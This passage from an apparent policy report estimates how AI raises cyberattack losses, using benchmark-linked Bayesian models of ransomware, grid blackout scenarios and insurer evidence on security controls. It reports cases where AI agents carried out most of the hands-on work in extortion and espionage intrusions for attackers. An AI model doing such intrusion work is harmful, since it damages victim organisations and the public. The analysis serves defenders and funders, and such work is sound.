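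An attack's overall chance of success falls quickly even when each stage usually works. The team put the chance of spreading through the victim's network at 65%, collecting its data at 90%, keeping contact with the malicious software at 90% and completing the encryption at 80%. These four stages alone cut the chance of success to 42%.

The third step estimates a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. The team started from an estimated 200 groups of this size that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 40% of these target firms in this size range, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year per group. The team chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which reflects how much work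 ten people can do. Published counts were little help. One total of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would mean 500 a day for every criminal in the business, so it presumably includes every automated probe.

All the stages together give a 6.4% chance of success, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million.

*10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year*

As a check, the team calculated each group's ransom income and scaled it up to all the criminals in the trade, which gave about $600 million a year. An outside estimate put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. This rough agreement is reassuring about the product of the factors, though errors in two of them could cancel out.

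The fourth step is to choose evidence of AI capability. The team reviewed more than 20 hacking benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies paid rewards. They ranked the tasks in each from easiest to hardest, so that a model's position in the ranking could represent its skill.

AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. Of BountyBench's 47 tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest, the best agent had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. Solving every task in order would give a total of 105 at task 14 and 120 at task 15, so they treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. The rule is simple and repeatable, but nobody knows whether an attacker whose AI solves such a scattered set of tasks does as well as one whose AI reliably solves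 the easiest 14.

In step five, experts estimate each factor on the assumption that attackers have AI that can solve a given benchmark task and all easier ones. Some factors are poorly matched to their benchmarks. For the size of the ransom, the team used Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. The benchmark score feeds into the stages of the attack, the number of groups, their attempts and the damage. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws every quantity from that expert's answers and multiplies them. It uses one expert per run because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many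 successes. Mixing experts would average out such views and make the result look more certain than it is.

The table shows the calculation for the example. It multiplies the most likely value of each factor and keeps attempts fixed at 200 per group, so it is much cruder than the team's simulation. The two right-hand columns use answers from simulated experts, which the next part describes.

| | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
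|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.10 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.47 billion |

Most of the increase in the middle column comes from a higher chance of success, which is a reason to choose controls that stop intruders over measures against any of the other factors. This isn't evidence about catastrophes, because each loss in the scenario is only about a million dollars.

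### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, with ranges and reasons, then discussed them with the others and made them again.

The panel agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, where disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The team also checked whether people whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine.

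Doing this for nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large.

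The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would give attackers less uplift than a weaker one. That can't be right, because they were told to assume that AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones.

### What the nine models show

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline, and AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. The October 2025 AI helped amateur phishing most, because language models already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their targets. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

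In the two exceptions, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall is an artifact of estimates that left out rare, extreme losses, which matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. Suppose the baseline ransom is $1 million nine times in ten and $20 million otherwise, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimate of $1 million to $1.5 million with AI raises the typical ransom but cuts the average by more than half, because it omits the $20 million cases. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in their own results. They suggest modeling the extreme losses separately, which nobody has yet done for these scenarios.

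They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions and describe them as illustrations of what such models could provide. They think the results may still help with relative judgments, such as which risks to address first. Even that seems optimistic, because a comparison between scenarios is sound only if the simulated experts are wrong by about the same factor in each, and the team could measure the experts' error in only one.

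Two further assumptions also raise the estimated uplift. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond. If only half of the relevant attackers could get unrestricted access, the uplift would be roughly half as large. Murray and colleagues left defenders out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to expect this, which is that the most capable AI may stay expensive to run. If a thorough AI check cost $500 per system, a company with 20,000 systems would pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick 50 and pay $25,000. If costs work this way, public money is best spent on software that many organizations share, because one check protects all of them.

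### When the benchmark runs out

The team's inputs have aged quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55% and 60% later that year. Scores on BountyBench were lower, with the best agent solving 12.5% of the tasks that require finding the flaw.

Once a model solves every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a much better one. The network would assign both the same risk, even if attackers got better results with the better model. The right-hand column is then a lower bound, and an uncertain one, because the experts filled it in before anyone had seen a model that solved every task.

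An analyst in late 2026 should probably start from that column anyway. The exploits that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos are well beyond what the best systems of October 2025 could do. They can't directly replace a BountyBench score, because many began from public flaws, while the SaferAI mapping uses the BountyBench tasks in which the AI has to find the flaw itself.

Harder puzzles would widen the range of skill the benchmarks can measure, but neither benchmark includes a security team that watches the network and removes intruders. The experts have to guess how well a model's skill would hold up against one. Real defenders affect how attackers behave. The security firm Secureworks, one of the sources for SaferAI's baseline, found that ransomware groups spent less than 24 hours inside a network in 2023, down from 4.5 days the year before, and attributed the drop to their fear of detection.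 A test on a defended network would therefore need to measure how quickly and quietly an AI works, as well as whether it succeeds. An AI that completes an attack in two hours may beat a defender who responds in six, while one that sets off every alarm may fail where a human would have gone unnoticed.

### Adding evidence from real attacks

Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley also propose Bayesian networks, but to set a threshold that developers and regulators can use to judge when a model's risk has become intolerable. Murray and colleagues estimate a loss from a benchmark score, whereas the Berkeley group would combine several kinds of evidence and revise the estimate as each arrives. The evidence would include benchmarks, exercises in which testers play the attacker, and reports of real incidents. The Berkeley group illustrates the approach with phishing and doesn't propose a specific threshold.

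An invented example shows what the extra evidence can add. Suppose an analyst gives a 40% chance that criminals can now use AI to carry out whole intrusions. A model then passes a benchmark, which the analyst thinks would happen 90% of the time if this were true and 50% of the time if it weren't. The estimate rises to 55%. Next comes a confirmed case of such an intrusion, which would turn up within a year 60% of the time if criminals had the capability and 10% of the time if they didn't. The estimate rises to 88%. The real case moves the estimate much more because it would be so surprising if the capability didn't exist. (The calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once the truth is known.)

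Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Anthropic found attackers using its own models. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

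The first case raises doubts about the models' result that attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. SaferAI's baseline assumes that a group of ten professionals makes 200 attempts a year. The one unskilled person in this case attacked 17 organizations a month and would make about as many attempts in a year if that pace lasted. Anthropic publicized the case because it was extraordinary, so it can't establish an average. But it suggests that a tenfold increase in attempts per person is possible for some attackers, which is a reason to raise the upper end of the estimate of attempts per attacker.

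Anthropic's reports on these cases show that AI can do certain work in real attacks, but not what share of attacks it makes possible. Anthropic can see misuse of its own models, but it can't see how many similar attackers use other models or none. Insurers and incident-response firms could help by recording, for each case, whether there were signs of AI use and how long the attack took.

### What a $100 billion blackout would take

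SaferAI's largest sabotage scenario cuts power to about a million customers. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers a far larger attack that causes $100 billion in losses. Losses that large would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

The estimate implies a cost of about $1,000 per person for the week, or $140 a day. At that rate, a week-long blackout would have to affect ten million people to cost $10 billion. A blackout affecting the million customers in SaferAI's scenario, perhaps 2.5 million people, would have to last about a month to cost as much.

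GovAI examines two ways an attack on the power grid could cause $100 billion in damage. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or set off a cascading blackout and keep it going. In both cases, the constraint is the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single difficult technical step that AI could solve. This is the main difference from destructive worms, where the exploit seems to be the step that holds most attackers back.

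Much of the difficulty in attacking a power grid is keeping the power off. According to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a preliminary analysis written around the end of 2024, operators can usually recover from a cascading blackout within 24 hours. When Russian hackers cut power in Kyiv in 2016, the outage lasted about an hour before staff restored the connection by hand at the substation. The analysis concluded that AI models were far from able to help much with a $100 billion attack, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview had solved only 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges. That score is now badly out of date. The other reason was the number of systems attackers would have to control at once, which doesn't depend on the score.

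GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for AI developers to adopt costly precautions designed around it, because AI that let low-skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere first. The strongest states may already be able to cause it, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside active conflict, so the effect of giving them more help is unclear. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look easier, and GovAI thinks they may make better thresholds.

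The same reasoning applies to hardening. If attackers need to succeed at 50 independent sites and have a 95% chance at each, their chance of succeeding at all 50 is 8%. Hardening that lowers the chance at each site to 90% cuts the overall chance to 0.5%. So modest improvements everywhere can be worth more than making a few sites nearly impregnable. This doesn't hold if all 50 sites accept commands from one supplier's software, just as a shared cloud supplier undermined the payments system's backup in the earlier example. Attackers can also try more sites than they need, which weakens the effect.

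Adding generation sites makes the grid more resilient if each has to be attacked separately, and more vulnerable if a few companies control them all remotely. This distinction may reconcile two views of the changing grid. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that spreading generation across many solar panels and batteries can make the grid more resilient, since attackers must disrupt far more targets to black it out. McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, who says expansion gives adversaries "a growing surface of attack". Johns Hopkins APL also notes that aggregators and startups increasingly control power from many small sources.

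Batteries International reports a modeling study in which attackers who controlled several hundred grid batteries could black out the whole United Kingdom, at a cost of £2 billion to £10 billion. A similar attack in Texas would cost $12 billion to $65 billion. A trade magazine's account of one model is thin evidence, but the British figures can be compared with GovAI's. They come to between $40 and $200 for each of 67 million people, which at GovAI's rate corresponds to a blackout of between seven hours and a day and a half. An outage of that length may cross the $10 billion line but would be far below $100 billion, almost entirely because it would not last long enough.

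There is a strong argument for spending on recovery, because it helps however capable the attackers' AI is. Spare transformers, the ability to run substations by hand and regular drills in restarting the grid all shorten a power outage, whatever caused it. Large transformers are built to order and take months to make, so a utility can't replace them quickly after an attack unless it already has spares.

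The weak point in this argument is the assumption that coordination will stay hard. AI agents seem to be good at running many operations in parallel, and in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, AI did most of the hands-on work against multiple targets. Those were separate thefts, though, and a failure at one didn't affect the others. A week-long blackout needs physical effects at many sites at about the same time, while the operators are fighting back. A grid planner would learn more from tests of whether agents can manage that than from another set of hacking puzzles.

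### How assumed capability can reorder two options

Invented numbers can again illustrate how this uncertainty affects a funding decision. Option D spends $10 million a year on spare equipment and restart drills at electricity companies. Without AI, state hackers have a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion blackout, and D would cut the harm by a fifth, averting an expected $20 million a year. Option E spends the same amount on finding and fixing flaws in a file-transfer program that thousands of companies use. Without AI, criminals have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $15 billion of harm through it, and E would remove a third of that risk, averting an expected $10 million a year.

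Suppose AI helps the criminals more than the state hackers, who were already capable.

| Assumed AI capability | Uplift for state hackers | Uplift for criminals | Loss averted by D | Loss averted by E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 1.5 | $22 million | $15 million |
| High | 1.3 | 4.0 | $26 million | $40 million |

D is better at the first two capability levels and E at the third. The ranking changes when uplift for criminals is more than twice the uplift for states. If the funder is sure that capability is at least moderate but unsure whether it is high, E is the better choice when the chance of high capability exceeds one in three.

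As with a break-even probability, people need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below one third. The uplift numbers are harder to agree on. The ranking here depends on a factor of two, but SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

The table also assumes that each option works equally well at every level of AI. D probably does, since a spare transformer is as useful after a sophisticated attack as after a crude one, but E may not. If better AI let criminals find new flaws almost as fast as the program's maintainers fixed old ones, E might remove only a sixth of the risk instead of a third. It would then avert $20 million at the high level, and D would be the better choice at all three levels.

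## How much security measures reduce losses

In the comparison at the end of the previous section, fixing flaws in a file-transfer program was the better buy if it removed a third of the risk, but not if it removed a sixth. Researchers have estimated such fractions for many controls, but almost always from data on ordinary cybercrime. An analyst therefore also has to judge how much of the measured effect would hold against an attack large enough to cause a catastrophe.

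The effect of a control is the share of expected loss it removes for a stated threat.

*effect = 1 − (expected loss with the control ÷ expected loss without it)*

A control that cuts the likelihood of a successful attack by 40% and the harm from one by 50% leaves 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the expected loss, a 70% reduction. Most studies measure only the effect on likelihood, usually the likelihood of an insurance claim. The analyst has to specify the threat because a control that stops most password thieves may do nothing against a tampered software update.

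### Eighteen studies and the ranking they support

Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) surveyed 30 practitioners about 20 standard controls in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*. The survey didn't produce a ranking, because most respondents rated every control effective or very effective and no control was among the top choices of more than seven people.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for field evidence instead and found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. Each study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers, test a security control, procedure or technology, and measure an outcome that matters to the whole organization, such as an insurance claim. They excluded studies from before 2017 because ransomware had changed the threat so much since then.

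The first rule excludes estimates like one for Cyber Essentials, a set of basic security controls that the UK government promotes. Researchers drew 200 known flaws at random, found that 137 of them could affect four invented companies, and calculated that the controls would at least partly counter 98.5% of those 137. But they assumed prompt patching, and attackers don't choose flaws at random. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited.

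Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from the 18 studies, along with an estimate of each variable's link to incidents. The studies differed too much to average, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for those that repeatedly came near the top. Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach and try to break into, came first. Organizations do this by closing unused network connections, removing unneeded software and replacing insecure default settings. Specialists call this hardening, a narrower use of the word than this report's. Patching speed came second. In one insurer's data, organizations running software too old to receive patches were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

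This ranking is tentative. Each study of the attack surface tested a different step, so the evidence doesn't show which step to take first. Much of an organization's attack surface also depends on its size. Among web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan took part in three of the studies that support fast patching, so those three are not independent confirmations.

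A security measure can also make breaches less likely but more expensive. The insurer At-Bay found a claims rate of 0.19% among firms running Microsoft's mail software on their own servers and 0.14%, or 26% lower, among those using Microsoft's cloud service. However, IBM found that breaches cost more at firms that were moving to the cloud. If each breach cost 36% more, that would cancel the savings from the lower claims rate.

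### What the ratios are worth to the next buyer

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched security questionnaires completed by the broker's clients with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the probability of an incident among organizations without the control by the probability among organizations with it. A ratio of 2 means that organizations with the control were half as likely to have an incident.

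The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how far total incidents would fall if every organization without the control adopted it. The calculation assumes that the control causes the whole difference.

| Control | Ratio | Organizations that have it | Fall in incidents if the rest adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
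| Advanced security software on each computer | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

Enforcing secure settings has by far the highest ratio, but almost everyone already does it. A funder paying for wider adoption would gain more from the two controls that most organizations lack, unless those controls cost much more.

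The 5.58 ratio is also fragile because only 4% of organizations lack the control. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 organizations, seven incidents among the 40 without the control and 29 among the 960 with it would give a ratio of 5.8. With three fewer incidents in the smaller group, the ratio would be 3.3.

### Why multi-factor authentication looks both excellent and weak

Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts with suspicious activity on Microsoft's business login service. They estimated that multi-factor authentication cuts the risk of compromise by 99.22%, and by 98.56% when the password has already leaked. Marsh McLennan studied whole organizations and found that those with multi-factor authentication had only about 31% fewer incidents (a ratio of 1.44), the weakest result among the 11 controls it tested.

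Both results can be right. Protecting an account makes that account safe, but the organization is safe only if attackers can't find an account without protection. Suppose a company protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts and thieves have the passwords to 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of those 50 is unprotected is about 40%.

Many incidents also have nothing to do with passwords. Daniel Woods has since read forensic reports on insurance claims. According to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, he found that stolen credentials, combined with a failure to enforce multi-factor authentication, were the root cause of around 40–60% of incidents. If half of all incidents start this way, and attackers find an unprotected account in 40% of them, multi-factor authentication prevents about 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.99 = 30% of incidents, almost exactly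 what the broker found. The 40% figure for unprotected accounts is invented, so the match shows only that the two studies are compatible.

The company's results for single questions are harder to explain. Organizations that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally means that the control raised the chance of an incident by 18%. More likely, these organizations differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more attractive to thieves.

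### What evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

An update from the same broker, Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), again lists hardening first, followed by security software on each computer, monitoring, staff training and practice at responding to incidents. Patching is no longer among the top five. Reports of this ranking differ, however, and Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts response planning at the top.

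The newer figures measure how well organizations use a control. Each additional 25 percentage points of computers covered by security software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach, which would compound to about 34% between no coverage and full coverage. Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than weaker forms. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly every organization now has some form of multi-factor authentication, so having it no longer distinguishes safe organizations from unsafe ones.

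Insurers' data from 2025 strengthen the case for exposing fewer systems to the internet. Staff use a virtual private network (VPN) to reach a company's network from outside, and attackers can try its login page if it is open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that policyholders of the insurer Coalition with such a page were three to four times more likely to have an incident, and those with exposed remote-desktop software were three to eight times more likely. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) traces 87% of ransomware claims to some form of remote access and none to email.

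At-Bay also reports that 60% of the victims of Akira, the most active ransomware group, had leading security software on their computers. This figure doesn't show how well the software works unless we know what share of all customers had it. If 60% did, it gave no protection, but if 80% did, customers who had it were about 62% less likely to become victims. The more useful finding is that the only Akira victims to avoid full encryption combined this software with people watching its alerts around the clock.

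Recent evidence for patching is weaker than earlier evidence. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examines 45 real incidents, many involving ransomware, and identifies patching as an effective control in 19 of them, or 42%, compared with 87.5% in an earlier study. Attackers have also become faster. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports that Woods and his colleagues at Coalition found that criminals start exploiting flaws 24 to 48 hours after publication, so patching within a week would be too late to stop them. Keeping a login page off the internet doesn't depend on patching faster than attackers can act, so the advantage of a small attack surface should grow as AI shortens the time from patch to exploit.

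### Whether the controls cause the difference

Firms often buy security because they have been attacked. Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 US organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of the same industry and similar size. In 2018, both groups had products covering about 1.5 of five basic security functions on average. By 2022, the victims covered 2.42 and the others 1.93. Comparing the groups only in 2022 could therefore make it seem that security products attract attacks.

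In the 2018 data, organizations that were about to be attacked owned an average of 2.43 security products, compared with 2.46 for those that weren't. The sample is small and the product database is incomplete, but this suggests that simply owning more products doesn't protect much.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed survey responses from 993 Israeli firms and found that those with more controls reported more incidents. Firms may add controls after an attack, so the researchers tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how many controls a firm has but is not a result of being attacked. Their instrument was whether the firm said it had fully implemented government guidance from 2017, at least two years before the incidents.

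The survey averages illustrate the method. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance averaged 15.8 of 20 controls, and 42% of them handled an incident within a year. The other firms averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% handled one. If the extra 1.1 controls account for the whole 7-point gap, each control lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 points. The full model also adjusts for size, industry and online presence. In that model, the chance of an incident falls from 81% to 58% when large, cloud-using firms go from 13 controls to 18, and from 80% to 42% when the riskiest firms adopt six basic controls, including strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption.

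This is the best causal evidence available, but it assumes that the guidance affects incidents only through the number of controls. A firm that works through 140 pages of guidance probably also configures its systems more carefully, and the estimated effect of the controls would include the effect of that care. The survey also counted failed attempts as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm, so the results provide little evidence about losses.

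Careful management distorts the other studies as well. In the Marsh McLennan data, patching high-severity flaws within a week had a higher ratio than patching critical ones that quickly, although critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because only very disciplined organizations hurry to fix the lesser flaws. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication can't help a victim restore files, so the gap probably arises because the organizations that use it are better run.

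Buying controls after an attack makes them look less effective than they are, while careful management makes them look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger for a given control. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that certified organizations make 92% fewer insurance claims, but the same biases could make that figure too high or too low.

Much of the data also comes from questionnaires. For patching, organizations reported their target time, which they may often miss. External scans avoid this problem but cover only internet-facing systems. Woods and Seymour warn that researchers study whatever is easy to measure, so the lack of a result for an internal control such as segmentation isn't evidence that it doesn't work.

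Commercial interests are also a concern. Microsoft and Google produced the favorable account-level studies of multi-factor authentication, and Woods now works for Coalition, whose data the review uses. He and Seymour answer that the top-ranked measures are routine tasks that any IT team can do using free public advice, which isn't the result a seller would invent. This is a reasonable defense of the ranking, but not of the sizes of individual effects.

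The biggest limitation of these claims data for estimating catastrophic risk is that the claims are far smaller than catastrophic losses. At-Bay's average claim in 2025 was $221,000, and about 45,000 such claims would total $10 billion. Coalition's average was $116,000 (reported in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026)). At-Bay's largest payment for business interruption was $5 million, capped by the policy's limit. A control that prevented only the largest losses would therefore barely change the data.

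### From routine attacks to catastrophic ones

One argument for using the measured effects anyway is that catastrophic attackers mostly get in the same way other criminals do, so the controls that stop criminals will stop them too. This holds only if the attackers do use the same routes, the controls work about as well against them, and the controls would still add protection to the systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

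A targeted intrusion by a state partly satisfies the first condition. States use stolen passwords and known flaws when those are enough, but they can also use flaws that nobody else knows about, which have no patch. The second condition holds less well. In Google's study, a login check tied to the user's device prevented 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks succeeded four times as often. A state team can also try repeatedly. If it attacks ten employees and each attempt independently has a 24% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 94%.

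The third condition often fails too. A payments company that matters to a whole country probably already has the basic controls, so the studies' comparison of companies with and without them doesn't measure what its next dollar would buy. That dollar may go to network segmentation or to hunting for intruders already inside, for which there is much less evidence.

For self-spreading malware, the case for patching is stronger, because each patched computer also protects others. *Bending the Curve* (2026) compares emergency patching against WannaCry to a vaccination campaign that pushes the number of vulnerable machines below the level at which an epidemic can grow. If each infected computer would infect four others when none had the patch, the worm stops growing once more than 75% have it. Below that level, a standard epidemic model gives the share that the worm eventually reaches:

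| Computers with the patch | Computers the worm infects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | almost none |

Raising the share of patched computers from 50% to 70% spares 30% of all computers from infection, although only 20% more install the patch. An insurer comparing patched firms with unpatched ones would miss the protection that unpatched firms get when others patch, so claims data may understate the value of patching against worms.

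This threshold can be too high to reach, however. Each machine infected by a worm that scans the internet by itself might infect 100 others before anyone cleans it, and stopping such a worm would take patches on 99% of machines. Murray and colleagues cite British government agencies, which estimate that up to 10% of devices are still unpatched after four months. With 10% unpatched, patching stops only worms that would otherwise spread from each infected machine to fewer than ten others. Patching does nothing against a worm that exploits an unknown flaw until someone writes the patch.

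A company's own security measures most clearly fall short when attackers compromise its supplier. At-Bay attributes 14% of claims to an attack on the customer's vendor or client, and calls these losses "virtually impossible to prevent" from the customer's side. Installing updates quickly can even increase the risk. If attackers hide malicious code in a supplier's update and someone notices after five days, a customer that installs updates within a day gets the code, while one that waits two weeks avoids it. Customers can test updates on a few machines first, but this also delays urgent fixes.

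Russian military hackers planted NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread using a leaked exploit and passwords taken from infected machines. The passwords let it reach computers that had been patched against the exploit, so tight limits on administrator rights and network segmentation would have contained it better than faster patching.

A practical way to use the routine figures is to apply them only to the part of the risk they describe. Suppose an analyst thinks that 40% of the payments company's catastrophic risk comes from attacks that exploit published flaws, and that faster patching would stop 54% of those attacks, as a ratio of 2.19 implies. Faster patching would then remove 0.4 × 0.54, or about 22%, of the company's catastrophic risk. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that patching works as well against states as against criminals. If it works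 half as well against states, the reduction is 11%.

### Measures that work whatever the attacker did

The case for spending on recovery applies well beyond the electricity grid. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, describe a disruption as a triangle in which performance drops and then climbs back, so the loss depends on both the depth of the drop and the time to recover.

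*loss ≈ ½ × depth of the drop × time to recover*

Suppose the $50 billion payments failure is a complete stop followed by a steady recovery over a month. Tested backups that cut the recovery to two weeks would roughly halve the loss. If shops could also keep taking 40% of payments offline, the remaining loss would fall by 40%, to about $15 billion. If the failure has a 0.10% chance of happening each year, the two measures together avert an expected $35 million a year, whether the cause is a state attacker, a worm or a bad update.

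There is evidence that recovery reduces harm in routine attacks. Coalition (2026) reports that 86% of policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 refused to pay, and credits backups and response plans. In At-Bay's data, the one-third of ransomware claims that involved business interruption cost three times as much as the rest, so restoring operations quickly could save a lot. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from a cybersecurity research center at Indiana University, includes isolated copies of data among its 12 priorities. For industrial systems, it adds restoration tests at least every quarter. The center built its lists by counting how many existing studies and guides recommend each control, so the lists reflect agreement among experts more than measured effects.

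In one study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, victims with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than victims without them, but victims who could actually restore their systems paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those who couldn't. Some of that 19-point gap must come from better management, because multi-factor authentication, which can't restore anything, was associated with a 12-point gap.

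Recovery also has limits that don't show up in routine data. Backups don't help with stolen data, and criminals have adjusted by stealing data as well as encrypting it. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* found that 70% of ransomware claims involved both theft and encryption, and that these cost twice as much as claims involving encryption alone. Attackers also look for backups and disable them, so copies on the same network may be lost with the originals.

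The more serious limit in a catastrophe is that everyone needs help at once. A firm hit alone can hire specialists within hours. If a worm hit 1,000 firms that needed outside help, and 50 response teams took two weeks for each restoration, the last firms would wait 38 weeks for a team to start. Incident-response firms were already turning victims away during the October surge in breaches. Recovery that an operator can do with its own staff and equipment is therefore worth more in a catastrophe than its record in ordinary incidents implies.

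There is much less evidence on manual operation and spare equipment. Staff restored power quickly in Kyiv in 2016, but that was one outage at one substation, and they would have had less to switch back on if the attack had also destroyed equipment. Utilities can practice manual operation, and the time it takes in drills would be better evidence than any insurer has. The time a spare transformer saves is more predictable, but its benefit depends on how many other transformers the same attack destroys.

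### Why fixing more flaws may not avert more harm

AI models can now find security flaws in large numbers, so programs that use them to fix flaws before attackers find them are appealing. Their output is easy to count. A program that spends $10 million and fixes 5,000 flaws pays $2,000 per flaw, and with next year's model the cost may fall to $200.

Suppose a program spends $10 million to fix 5,000 flaws, or $2,000 per fix. If attackers would ever exploit only 5% of those flaws, only 250 of the fixes matter, and each of those effectively costs $40,000. Perhaps only a handful of the 250 are in systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

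How much a fix helps also depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a piece of software has 25 serious flaws, the defenders fix 20, and an attacker has found three at random. There is about an even chance that the defenders have fixed all three. If the software had 1,000 serious flaws, the same 20 fixes would barely hinder the attacker, because the chance of fixing all three would be below one in 100,000. A report of 20 fixes for $40,000 would look equally good in both cases.

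Overlap between independent searches is one sign of which case applies. If two AI models search the same code separately and one finds half of the flaws the other found, the flaws are probably few enough for fixing to work. If their lists hardly overlap, the money may be better spent on rewriting the code or limiting the damage an intruder can do. A funder could require this test using a small part of a program's budget.

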